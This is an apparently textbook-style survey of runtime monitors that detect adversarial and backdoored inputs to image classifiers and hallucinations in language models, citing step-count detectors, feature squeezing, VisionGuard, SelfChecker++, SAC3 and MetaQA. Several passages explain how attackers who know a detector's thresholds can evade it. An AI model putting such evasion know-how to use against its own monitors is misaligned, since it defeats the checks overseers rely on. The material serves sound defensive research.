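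The other method needs adversarial images as well as ordinary ones. The developers record counts for 1,000 of each. The monitor finds the 100 recorded counts nearest to the new input's count and flags the input if most of them came from adversarial images. This method can fit an irregular distribution of counts better than the simpler one, which uses only ordinary images, but the developers have to guess which attacks to include.

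Both methods can combine several attacks. The z-score version runs four detectors on each input and flags the input if at least two mark it as suspicious. On MNIST, this rule caught 98.7% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 5.2% of ordinary digits. Requiring only one detector caught 99.9% of adversarial examples but wrongly flagged 25.2% of ordinary digits. Requiring all four eliminated false alarms but missed more than a quarter of the adversarial examples.

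### How well the count detects tampering

The table gives the share of each attack's adversarial examples that the two-out-of-four rule caught. DeepFool is the attack described earlier.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 99.1% | 70.8% | 97.2% |
| Saliency-map attack | 99.8% | 98.2% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 95.7% | 78.9% | 96.4% |
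| False alarms | 5.2% | 9.8% | 11.8% |

The version trained on adversarial examples did better on CIFAR-10, catching 82.9% of the one-step examples and 89.9% of the Carlini–Wagner examples with 7.6% false alarms. On ImageNet, it caught 90.0% of the one-step examples, fewer than the other version, with slightly fewer false alarms. The attackers in these tests knew the model but did not know about the detector.

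The one-step attack is again the hardest to detect on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to weak models, on which even ordinary images are easy to attack. They measured detection with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary input, which is 0.5 for guessing. With the iterated attack as the measure, the AUC was 0.71 for a model with 80.3% test accuracy, 0.90 for one with 90.5% and 0.998 for one with 96.2%, although the last test used a different version of the one-step attack.

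Weak models can't be the whole explanation, because the same detector reached an AUC of 0.998 for Carlini–Wagner examples on the 80.3% model. The count therefore worked even on a poor model when the examples stopped almost exactly at the boundary, whereas the one-step examples had gone further past it.

False alarms would be a serious burden in ordinary use. Suppose 10 out of every 10,000 images that reach the ImageNet model are adversarial. The monitor would catch nearly all 10, but at a false-alarm rate of 11.8% it would also flag about 1,180 ordinary images. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged images would be adversarial. The developers can lower the false-alarm rate by moving the threshold, but the monitor would then miss more attacks.

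The measurement can be quick. On ImageNet, the iterated attack needed an average of one step to change the answer to an adversarial image and four for an ordinary one. With the threshold at two steps, it detected 95.2% of the adversarial images and accepted 89.6% of the ordinary ones. Each step took 18 milliseconds, so an ordinary image took about 72 milliseconds. Zhao and colleagues point out that the monitor could stop at the threshold, because an input whose answer hasn't changed by then will be accepted anyway. Developers can't adjust a threshold of two finely, because the next possible settings are one and three. A smaller step size would give a finer scale but would need more steps.

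The boundary attack is much slower because it uses only the model's labels. It took an average of 451 steps for an ordinary ImageNet image, at 97 milliseconds each, or about 44 seconds.

### When a high count is the warning sign

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, had earlier used the same measurement in the opposite way, with a detector that rejects an input if it takes too many steps to attack. They start from the observation that a deliberate search soon finds a small change to an ordinary photograph that alters the model's answer, but random noise of moderate size rarely alters it. The changes that alter the answer can be small but lie in few directions, so an attack that follows the gradient finds them and random noise usually misses them.

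The first of their two tests measures stability under noise. The monitor adds random noise η to the input and calculates

D = ‖h(x) − h(x + η)‖₁,

where h(x) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes. The norm here adds up the sizes of all the changes in probability. A large D is suspicious. An adversarial example that has barely crossed the boundary tends to fail this test, because a random nudge can send it back.

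An attacker can pass the noise test by pushing the image further into the wrong class, where noise no longer affects the answer. The second test is meant to catch such images. The monitor attacks the input and counts the steps needed to change the answer, since an image pushed this far needs more steps than an ordinary photograph. Yu and colleagues run the attack twice, once towards a randomly chosen class and once towards any class other than the predicted one. The monitor rejects the input if D or either count exceeds its threshold.

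In an experiment on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the noise test perfectly separated real images from those made by an attack designed only to cause misclassification. The number of steps needed to move the attacked images to a random class looked normal. When the attack was also designed to pass the noise test, its images began to look as stable as real photographs after about 100 rounds of adjustment. At about the same point, their step counts began to rise above the normal range.

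When attackers did not know about the detector and could change each pixel by at most 3% of its range, the combined tests caught at least 97.6% of adversarial ImageNet images, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Raising the limit to 10%, which often leaves visible damage, reduced detection to 89.6% for one attack and 57.0% for another. When attackers knew about the detector and used the 10% limit, the lowest detection rates were 49% on one ImageNet network and 47% on another. The false-alarm rate in those tests was 20%, so flagging images at random at the same rate would have caught 20% of the adversarial ones.

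The method assumes that ordinary inputs tolerate noise and lie close to a decision boundary. Yu and colleagues say this fails on CIFAR-10 and advise against using the detector where the assumptions don't hold. Their CIFAR-10 model tolerated only a tenth as much noise as their ImageNet model. CIFAR-10 images also contain far fewer pixel values than ImageNet images, and theory suggests that this puts ordinary images further from the boundary. The model was often so confident about ordinary images that attacks towards any other class took an excessive number of steps, so a high step count is a poor sign of tampering.

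### Using two thresholds

Zhao and colleagues flag inputs with low step counts, while Yu and colleagues flag those with high counts. The two rules are compatible because they target different attackers. An adversarial example that has barely crossed the boundary is unusually easy to attack, while one pushed deep into the wrong class is unusually hard, and ordinary inputs lie in between. An ordinary ImageNet photograph whose classification changes after four attack steps is close to the boundary, but an adversarial one whose classification changes after a single step is closer.

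An attacker can control how many steps it takes to attack an adversarial example again. Zhao and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has a setting for how confidently the model should give the wrong answer. At the lowest setting, the MNIST examples needed about one step to attack again. At higher settings, the average rose to 10, 20, 31 and finally 43 steps. Over the same range, the Euclidean size of the changes to the digits grew by less than half, from 1.71 to 2.53.

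A monitor can therefore use both a lower and an upper threshold. Suppose again that ordinary inputs take 60 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and that their step counts follow a bell curve. To flag the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of counts, the developers set the thresholds 1.645 standard deviations from the mean, at 27.1 and 92.9. The monitor accepts counts from 28 to 92.

| Input | Steps | Low threshold only | High threshold only | Both |
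|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 55 | accept | accept | accept |
| Adversarial, barely across the boundary | 2 | flag | accept | flag |
| Adversarial, deep in the wrong class | 140 | accept | flag | flag |
| Adversarial, at a moderate depth | 50 | accept | accept | accept |

No pair of thresholds can separate adversarial examples at the depth in the last row from ordinary photographs, because both take the same number of steps to attack. An attacker who knows the thresholds could aim for that depth. Yu and colleagues designed the noise test to catch more of these examples, reasoning that an image close enough to the boundary to have a normal step count should still be sensitive to noise. The worst-case results of 49% and 47% suggest that many images escape both tests.

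Checking for the second threshold more than doubles the work for ordinary inputs, which make up nearly all the traffic. A monitor that looks only for low counts can accept an input after 27 steps if the answer has not changed. To look for high counts as well, it has to continue until the answer changes or the count reaches 93, which takes about 60 steps for a typical ordinary input. Yu and colleagues' detector took about five seconds for an ordinary ImageNet photograph, 4.5 of them on the attack towards any other class.

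High counts also occur with backdoor attacks, a different kind of tampering in which someone alters a model's training so that a particular pattern, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, always produces a chosen answer. The pattern has to work on many different images, so training makes the model's response to it very stable. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Attack as Detection* that inputs carrying the pattern are harder to attack than ordinary ones, so a monitor that flagged only low counts would accept them as especially reliable. Waiting for attacks on these inputs to succeed would take too long, so their detector runs a fixed number of steps and then examines the activity inside the network.

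### Comparing directions instead of distances

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, avoid the long search by measuring which way an attack pushes. Their detector takes single steps and records how the network's internal representation of the image moves. For an image I and a class c, the movement is

v(I, c) = f(I′) − f(I),

where I′ is the image after a one-step attack using class c, and f is the output of a chosen layer of the network. The detector compares these movements for three images: the input, a copy with up to three pixels randomly altered, and a stored ordinary image from the predicted class that resembles the input most closely.

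For an ordinary input, the three movements should point in similar directions, because the small random change shouldn't matter and the stored image lies in the same region as the input, with the same boundaries around it. An adversarial example has been moved into the predicted class from another region, so its direction of movement often shifts after a small random change and differs from that of the stored image.

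The detector measures the angle between each pair of movements. It repeats this for the four classes with the highest predicted probabilities, which takes 12 one-step attacks, four on each of the three images. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then turns the angles into one score. The method takes the same amount of computation for every input, unlike a search for the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the AUC for detecting the one-step attack rose from 0.941 with one class to 0.998 with four, and adding a fifth class did not improve it.

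Wu and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet across five attacks. Because the random forest has to learn from adversarial examples, they also trained it on the one-step attack alone and tested it on the other four. For one ImageNet network, the AUC was still at least 0.996 on each. For another, it fell from 0.910 to 0.837 on the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the detector doesn't always generalize to an attack it wasn't trained on.

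Two choices in the experiments limit what these figures show about a monitor. Wu and colleagues used only images that the model classified correctly and that an attack could change, which leaves out both the model's natural mistakes and its most stable answers. They compared their method with only the noise test from Yu and colleagues' detector, without its step counts, so the comparison can't settle which of the complete detectors is better.

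### Recovering the original answer

A second attack can help correct the answer to an adversarial example as well as expose the example. If the example lies just across the boundary from its original class, the answer the model gives when the attack pushes it back across is probably the right one. Morimoto and colleagues use this to correct inputs that a separate detector has flagged. They point out that a self-driving car can't ignore a doctored stop sign, because it would then fail to stop, and that stopping at every suspicious sign would also be dangerous.

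The method attacks the flagged image until its label changes, then reports the new label. Tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet used 1,000 adversarial examples for each of seven attacks, all made from images that the model had originally classified correctly. When the original attack was untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as success, the method recovered the original label in at least 91% of cases for every attack and image set. It worked even when the second attack didn't retrace the first. For a local-search attack on CIFAR-10, the second change was almost at right angles to the first, but 91% of the examples still returned to the correct class.

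The method did much worse on some attacks aimed at a particular wrong class. It recovered only 12% to 17% of the labels when a one-step attack targeted the class that the model ranked fifth. Another class may lie between the false class and the true one, in which case the image enters that class first. The method recovered 85% to 89% of the labels when an iterated attack had the same target but made much smaller changes to the image.

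The correction also works only if the detector is right. Morimoto and colleagues assume that every image they receive is adversarial, and their attack is designed to continue until the label changes. If the detector has flagged an ordinary image that the model classified correctly, a successful attack replaces the right answer with a wrong one. At the 11.8% false-alarm rate that Zhao and colleagues measured on ImageNet, this could make up to 118 of every 1,000 correct answers wrong. Automatic correction would need a detector with far fewer false alarms, or a system in which adversarial inputs are common.

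## Can random or meaning-preserving changes replace a deliberate attack?

Random or meaning-preserving changes can often replace a deliberate attack when the aim is to spot inputs that someone has already tampered with. The monitor blurs, compresses or mirrors the input, or adds random noise to it, and checks whether the model's answer changes. This takes less computation than an attack, but it doesn't search for the most damaging change, so it usually misses the small changes that could alter the model's answer to an untampered input.

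### Rules about how the answer should change

Software testers use the name "metamorphic relation" for the kind of rule that Murphy and Kaiser checked in running programs, which links a known change in the input to an expected change in the output. If f is the model, T the change to the input and S the expected change to the output, the rule is

f(T(x)) = S(f(x)).

Slight blurring should not change the class of a road sign, so T can blur the image and S leave the class unchanged. For a network that steers a car from a camera image, T can mirror the image and S reverse the steering angle. If the network steers 5 degrees left on the original image, it should steer 5 degrees right on the mirrored one. The actual angle seldom matches the expected one exactly, so designers allow a tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 degree, the monitor accepts 4.6 degrees right and flags 2 degrees right.

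Autonomous-driving researchers use more elaborate relations in tests before release. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) tests whether a car avoiding an obstacle keeps the same steering when the tester adds other road users to the scene. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) inserts an object into a scene observed by several vehicles that share sensor data. The system should then detect the new object and everything it detected before. To check relations like these, a monitor in a moving car would have to redraw the scene within milliseconds, whereas mirroring or blurring an image takes little computation.

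Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied monitors for a network that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* sorts runtime monitors into those that check the operating conditions, those that look for inputs unlike the training data, and those that look for abnormal behaviour in the model. Its review of earlier work describes none that checks a metamorphic relation. The closest monitor looks for objects that vanish or change label between video frames. It generates no probes, but it relies on a similar rule, that the model's answer should hardly change in a thirtieth of a second because the scene hardly does.

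### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, detect adversarial images by simplifying them. An image contains far more detail than a classifier needs, and attackers hide their changes in that detail. The monitor works as follows:

1. The model answers the original image with a list of probabilities, one per class.
2. The monitor makes several simplified copies, each with a different "squeezer".
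3. The model answers the copies.
4. For each copy, the monitor adds up the changes in the probabilities, as Yu and colleagues' noise test does. The total lies between 0 and 2.
5. The monitor flags the image if the largest total exceeds a threshold.

One squeezer reduces the number of colour levels. With a single bit per pixel, brightness below 0.5 becomes 0 and brightness above it becomes 1, so an attacker's change from 0.10 to 0.40 has no effect. Another squeezer replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated altered pixels. A third averages similar patches from a wider area.

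Suppose the model gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and smoothing the image changes these to 20% and 80%. The two changes add up to 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, which is above the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, so the monitor flags the image. If the probabilities had moved from 55% and 45% to 45% and 55%, the label would also have changed, but the changes would add up to only 0.2 and the monitor would accept the answer.

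Xu and colleagues set the threshold without adversarial examples, so that at most 5% of a set of ordinary images exceeded it. On new images, the monitor caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, with 4.0% false alarms. It caught 84.5% on CIFAR-10, with 4.9% false alarms, and 85.9% on ImageNet, with 8.3% false alarms.

These averages hide large differences between attacks. The table compares feature squeezing with Zhao and colleagues' detector, which counts the steps an attack needs.

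| | Squeezing, CIFAR-10 | Step count, CIFAR-10 | Squeezing, ImageNet | Step count, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 20.8% | 70.8% | 43.4% | 97.2% |
| DeepFool | 77.4% | 98.5% | 78.6% | 99.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 100% | 78.9% | 91.5–100% | 96.4% |
| False alarms | 4.9% | 9.8% | 8.3% | 11.8% |

The comparison is rough because the two teams used different networks and attack settings, the step counter raised more false alarms, and each squeezing figure is based on about 50 images. Even so, the gap on the one-step attack is large. Xu and colleagues suspect that this attack makes bigger changes than their squeezers can undo. That fits the earlier finding that one-step examples on CIFAR-10 lie further past the decision boundary than those from other attacks. Xu and colleagues report no running time for the complete monitor, but its three squeezers require three more runs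 of the model per image.

### VisionGuard

Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*, designed a simpler monitor for perception systems, the networks that interpret camera images in machines such as self-driving cars. It makes a single probe by saving the image as a JPEG file at a quality setting of 92, which discards a little fine detail. The model then answers both versions. To compare the two lists of probabilities, p and q, VisionGuard uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

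D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

which is zero when the lists are identical. The order of p and q matters, so VisionGuard calculates the divergence both ways and keeps the smaller result. For the cat image whose probabilities moved from 90% and 10% to 20% and 80%, the two results are 1.15 and 1.36, so it uses 1.15. It flags the image if this figure reaches a threshold.

Kantaros and colleagues report AUC scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, but not detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold. Across several attacks and settings, the AUC was between 0.86 and 0.998 on ImageNet and between 0.77 and 0.94 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it fell as low as 0.57 for the one-step attack. The images VisionGuard was supposed to flag included ordinary ones that the network had misclassified, so the scores partly measure how well it detects those mistakes.

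The check took 1.6 milliseconds for an MNIST image, 18.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 80 for an ImageNet image. Zhao and colleagues' iterated attack took about 72 milliseconds for an ordinary ImageNet image. The computers and networks differed, but a fixed transformation is clearly not always much faster than a short attack.

A camera monitor must also tolerate harmless noise, such as dust on the lens, without raising an alarm. VisionGuard did this when Kantaros and colleagues added random noise to ordinary images: it could not distinguish the noisy images from the clean ones, with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.55.

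*Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur and Kantaros, 2023) extends VisionGuard to video by taking a majority vote over frames. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of ordinary frames and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five ordinary frames wrongly flags them 0.9% of the time. But successive frames look alike, so the errors tend to occur together and the real improvement is smaller. Waiting for five frames also takes a sixth of a second at 30 frames a second.

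### No single transformation catches every attack

In *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested nine kinds of transformation on ImageNet photographs. Shifting the image by one pixel caught every adversarial example from the Carlini–Wagner attack and 78% from the one-step attack, but only 32% from the iterated attack, with 9% false alarms. Replacing each pixel with the brightest one nearby caught 88% of the iterated examples, but raised false alarms on 21% of ordinary images.

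Liu and colleagues then trained a small neural network to combine the scores from all nine transformations. The AUC rose to 0.97, from 0.90 for the best single transformation. The combined detector needs nine extra runs of the model. They also trained it on examples of the same three attacks they used to test it, so it may perform worse on an unfamiliar attack.

### SelfChecker and SelfChecker++

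*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) presents SelfChecker, a monitor that checks whether a model's earlier layers disagree with its final answer, instead of comparing its answers on two inputs. This can reveal errors because the earlier layers sometimes point to the right class even when the final answer is wrong. SelfChecker++, the extended version in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, adds a transformed input.

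Before deployment, the developers run the training images through the network and record the typical activity in each layer for each class. SelfChecker++ then handles a new image in these steps:

1. It finds the class that each layer's activity most resembles.
2. It takes a vote among selected layers, which the developers have chosen separately for each possible answer. If at least half disagree with the network's answer, it raises a provisional alarm.
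3. It takes a second, weighted vote, which can cancel the alarm or raise one that the first vote missed.
4. If the alarm stands, it generates a new image that resembles the original.
5. The network answers the new image, and SelfChecker++ offers that answer as a replacement.

The new image comes from a generative network trained to produce images like those in the training data. SelfChecker++ searches for the generated image closest to the flagged one, using 200 steps from each of two random starting points. This is meant to keep the content of the original and remove the attacker's changes. SelfChecker++ does not use this transformation to decide whether to raise the alarm.

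Across twelve combinations of network and image set, SelfChecker++ flagged 63.1% of wrong answers and 5.8% of right ones. Most of the false alarms came from one weak network, which classified only 44% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. SelfChecker++ flagged nearly half of those correct answers. Without that network, the average false-alarm rate would be 1.9%. In a separate test with four attacks, SelfChecker++ detected 70.1% of adversarial examples on average, with a false-alarm rate of 4.1%.

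The layer check alone took 35 milliseconds on average. When an alarm made SelfChecker++ generate a replacement image, the total for a 20-layer network rose to 259 milliseconds. Xiao and colleagues consider this delay acceptable for medical images or airport screening, but say that real-time driving needs a faster check.

SelfChecker++'s replacement answers raised the networks' accuracy on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images from 48.7% to 69.6%. Replacing every image with a generated one cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 48% to 27%, because the generated photographs had often lost the details that identify the class. A monitor that treated any change of answer on these images as a warning would therefore raise many false alarms.

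Xiao and colleagues also ran the layer check on two steering networks. It caught 99% of the abnormal steering decisions by the first and 93% by the second, with false-alarm rates of 9.4% and 4.6%. Abnormal decisions were so rare that, judging from the reported scores, only about a third of the alarms on the first network and a quarter on the second were correct.

### Why random probes are a weak search

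If one direction in a million changes the model's answer within the radius, a monitor that tries 100 random directions has a 0.01% chance of finding one. It would need almost 700,000 tries for a 50% chance. An attack that follows the gradient can often find such a direction in one calculation.

Suppose a simple classifier computes its score by adding some of its 10,000 input numbers and subtracting the rest, and its answer changes when the score falls below 0. The current score is 50, and the monitor may raise or lower each number by 0.01. An attack moves each number in the direction that lowers the score, so the changes add up to 100 and the score falls to −50. If the monitor picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by only about 1, so the answer stays the same.

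The gap between random changes and a deliberate attack grows with the size of the input. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the decision boundary is flat or only slightly curved, a change in a random direction must typically be about √d times as long as the shortest change that alters the answer, where d is the number of values in the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, and for an ImageNet image it is about 388. If the monitor instead picks 1% of the dimensions at random and attacks within them, the change needs to be only about ten times as long as the shortest one.

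In experiments, random changes missed most of the errors that a deliberate attack found. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found that a gradient attack could change a standard network's answer on 94.2% of ImageNet photographs. They then tried 2,000 random changes on photographs vulnerable to the attack, with each change up to ten times as large as the successful attack, and only 2.5% of these photographs ever changed class. On CIFAR-10, where images are smaller, random changes up to ten times as large as the attack altered the answer for 41% of vulnerable images, but those up to twice as large did so for only 0.17%.

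Random probes can still detect tampering because many adversarial examples lie almost on the decision boundary. In Morimoto and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the average move needed to change the label was 0.0010 for adversarial examples and 0.235 for ordinary photographs. A random change of length 1 typically moves an ImageNet image about 0.0026 towards or away from a flat boundary. For an adversarial example at the average distance, one such change would send it back across the boundary about 35% of the time, and at least one of five would do so about 88% of the time. An ordinary photograph would need a move about 90 times the typical size, so it would keep its label and pass the test.

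Random noise can also support a certificate for an answer, but this takes a statistical argument and many more noisy copies.

### What the cheaper probes do better

Feature squeezing and VisionGuard need only the model's output probabilities, not the internal parameters that a gradient attack uses, so a company can use them with a model it rents. SelfChecker++ lacks this advantage because it needs the activity of internal layers. Testing with meaning-preserving changes also extends to language models, where the probes are reworded prompts.

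Fixed probes can run in parallel as soon as the input arrives because none of them depends on another's result. Each step of an iterated attack needs the result of the previous step. If one run of the model takes 10 milliseconds, ten fixed probes could finish in about 10 milliseconds with enough processors, but ten attack steps would take at least 100.

Blurring, compression and small shifts also resemble what happens to images in real use. If a slight blur changes how the model classifies a sign, a dirty lens might do the same, and an engineer can understand the fault and add blurred signs to the training data. An attack, by contrast, may find a pattern of pixel changes that no camera would produce.

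### When the relation is false

A metamorphic relation may hold for most inputs and fail for some. Mirroring a sign with text makes the text unreadable, so a changed answer doesn't show that the original one was unreliable. Mirroring a "turn left" sign turns it into a "turn right" sign. If the relation requires the class to stay the same, the monitor would reject the answer of a model that classifies both signs correctly and accept the answer of a model that ignores the direction of the arrow.

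Rules for testing driving models also have exceptions. Mirroring a road puts its traffic on the wrong side, so reversing the steering angle may be wrong at a roundabout. Adding another car should change the steering if that car is where the vehicle was about to swerve.

A monitor raises false alarms when the relation it checks doesn't hold for ordinary inputs. Liu and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary images when they flipped the photographs from left to right, and 43% when they turned them upside down. Smoothing can also destroy information that the model needs. The median filter that Xu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 lowered the network's accuracy from 94.8% to 89.3%, so it must have turned at least 5.5% of the answers from right to wrong.

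Raising the threshold removes false alarms, but it can make the monitor useless. Reducing CIFAR-10 photographs to one bit per colour changed the network's answers so much that Xu and colleagues had to set the threshold at 1.9997 out of a possible 2. The monitor then caught only 1.3% of adversarial examples.

Designers can instead limit each relation to the inputs it suits, for example by never mirroring arrow signs. But the monitor has to rely on the model's own answer to recognise an arrow sign, so it will still mirror a "turn left" sign that the model has mistaken for a speed limit.

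Another option is to check each altered input before using it. *AutoMT* (2025), which derives driving tests from traffic rules, discards an altered scene if it fails any of three checks. One check uses a language model to confirm that the road type has not changed. Testers have time for this before release, but a runtime monitor would have to finish checking before the system could act.

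## How are language models checked by altering their inputs at run time?

A monitor for a language model sends the model altered versions of a prompt and checks whether the responses agree. Researchers use these monitors to catch false answers by rewording a question or claim, and to catch hostile prompts by changing the text so that the attack stops working. Most of these monitors don't search for the most damaging change, so they are more like feature squeezing than a gradient attack.

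### Why text is harder to probe than images

A norm gives a usable limit for images because a tiny change to the pixels rarely alters what the image shows. Text has no equivalent measure. Adding "not" to "the drug is safe for children" reverses its meaning, while "children can take this medicine without danger" shares almost no words with the original but means nearly the same. The monitor therefore has to assess a change by its effect on meaning, and a rewording can alter the meaning by accident.

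Many questions also have several correct answers. If someone asks for a city with more rainfall than Seattle, a model can answer Miami one time and New Orleans the next, and be right both times.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens, and at a temperature of zero the model always picks the most likely one.

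Suppose a model gives its usual answer 80% of the time. If the monitor repeats the unaltered question three times and flags the first answer if any new answer differs, it will flag the usual answer 49% of the time. Requiring at least two of the three new answers to differ from the first reduces this to about 10%. Designers can also lower the temperature, or compare how much the answers vary across altered prompts with how much they vary across repeats of the original.

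### Deciding whether two answers agree

The simplest test counts the words that two answers share. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of words shared by two short answers by the number of different words in both. "James Horner" and "Horner" score 1/2, which just meets the paper's 0.5 threshold for counting as the same answer. The test can fail badly on full sentences. "Mozart was born in Salzburg" and "Mozart was not born in Salzburg" contradict each other but score 0.83, because they share five of six words.

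A stricter test uses entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, treat two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other, and use a language model to decide. This test counts the two Mozart sentences as different, but it does the same with "Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867", because the shorter answer doesn't entail the date. A monitor using it could therefore raise a false alarm when one answer only adds a detail.

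When the monitor has reworded the question, it has to compare each question and answer as a pair, because different answers can be consistent. For example, "yes" in reply to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "no" in reply to "Does 3691 have a factor other than 1 and itself?"

Any of these tests can be wrong, and a monitor that uses a language model as the judge inherits that model's mistakes. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) avoided the problem by studying only multiple-choice questions, where two answers agree if they are the same option.

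### Rewording the question

Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. SelfCheckGPT, an early detector, asks the same question repeatedly and treats disagreement as a warning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, noticed that a model may repeat a falsehood each time it gets the same wording, yet answer correctly when the wording changes. Their method works as follows:

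1. The model answers the original question.
2. It writes ten questions with the same meaning.
3. It compares each new question with the original, and the monitor discards any whose meaning has changed.
4. It answers the remaining questions.
5. It judges whether each new question and answer, taken together, agree with the original pair.
6. The monitor flags the original answer if the share of disagreements exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5.

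If each comparison takes a separate call to the model, this adds 31 calls: one to write the questions, ten to check them, ten to answer them and ten to compare the results. Zhang and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off after about five questions and suggest using two to four. Three questions would add ten calls.

In one example, GPT-3.5 generated the answer that 3691 is not prime because 7 and 13 divide it. In fact, 3691 is prime.

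| Question | Answer | Agrees with the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Is 3691 a prime number? | No | (original answer) |
| Is the number 3691 prime? | Yes | no |
| Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one? | Yes | no |
| Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691? | Yes | no |

The answers to all three altered versions disagree with the original answer, so the score is 3/3 = 1 and the monitor flags the original answer. Repeating the original question didn't reveal the error, because the model said "no" all three times, once with a different pair of false factors.

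If the model had also denied that 3691 was prime in reply to the three altered questions, the score would have been 0 and the monitor would have accepted the falsehood. Ganesh and colleagues report a similar real case, in which they asked Llama3-8B-Instruct how to treat a pregnant woman with symptoms of Lyme disease and shuffled the order of the possible answers. The model chose tetracycline every time, although that drug, unlike amoxicillin, has known risks in pregnancy. A related model, Llama3-8B, made the same mistake on the original question but changed its answer when the order changed, so a monitor could have caught the mistake.

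### How well rewording works

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 500 questions about prime numbers and 500 about whether a state had ever had a senator who attended a particular college. They attached a false answer to each question. With a threshold of 0.5, rewording the questions exposed 93.2% of the false answers about primes and 97.0% of those about senators. Repeating the unchanged questions exposed only 48.2% and 29.6%, respectively. With GPT-4, rewording exposed fewer of the false answers about senators, 61.6%.

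This test was easier than it looks because all questions of the same type had the same right answer. Every number was prime, so a model that said "yes" to any reworded question about primes would have exposed all the false answers without being able to recognise a prime. Likewise, the right answer to every senator question was "no".

The gain was smaller on open questions, for which Zhang and colleagues checked the model's own answers by hand. On 250 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, rewording the questions instead of repeating them raised the AUC from 0.742 to 0.813. On 250 questions that people had typed into a search engine, it raised the AUC from 0.705 to 0.772.

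Asking a second model the same questions raised the AUC on HotpotQA to 0.880 but lowered it to 0.727 on the search-engine questions. Second models also did poorly on the senator questions because they often refused to answer.

### Altering the answer instead

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) presents MetaQA, a method that alters the model's answer rather than the question. It uses two metamorphic relations: a model that accepts a statement should also accept a restatement of it and reject its negation. The model writes several restatements and negations of its answer, then judges each one separately as true, false or "not sure". Rejecting a restatement or accepting a negation scores 1, the expected judgement scores 0, and "not sure" scores 0.5. MetaQA flags the answer as a hallucination if the average score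 is at least 0.5.

In one case, a model said that humans use about 10% of their brains, which is a myth. When asked again, it mostly repeated the claim, and SelfCheckGPT gave the claim a score of only 0.2. But the model rejected restatements of the claim and accepted most of its negations when asked to judge them. MetaQA gave the answer a score of 0.75 and so flagged it. One of the negations was faulty because it said that 90% of the brain goes unused, which is the same myth. Yang and colleagues name such errors as a weakness of MetaQA.

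MetaQA was tested on 1,582 questions with four models. With GPT-4o, it caught 50% of the false answers on average, and 70% of its flags were correct. SelfCheckGPT caught 31%, and 63% of its flags were correct. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, 18% of GPT-4o's answers were false. At the rates MetaQA achieved there, it would flag about 112 of every 1,000 answers, and 83 of those would be false. About 11% of the answers it accepted would still be false.

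Yang and colleagues recommend ten altered statements, which take two calls to write and ten to judge, so the monitor adds 12 calls to each answer. Depending on the model, a complete check used 14 to 16 times as many tokens as a plain answer, compared with 18 to 22 times for SelfCheckGPT.

### What later studies found

Later work found that these checks measure how consistent a model's answers are, which is a poor guide to whether they are correct. Ganesh and colleagues examined 16 models on eight sets of questions. On a set of medical questions, changing the prompt's layout barely affected a model's overall accuracy but changed more than half of its answers, so a monitor that withheld every answer that changed would have withheld most of them. Ganesh and colleagues also found that common detectors mainly separated consistent answers from inconsistent ones, whether or not the answers were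 correct.

Models often repeat the same falsehood. Darshan and colleagues asked four models the same questions three times each. When all three answers were wrong, at least two gave the same falsehood in 16% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. Tan and colleagues found that larger models make fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones. A second model can help because it tends to make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating it.

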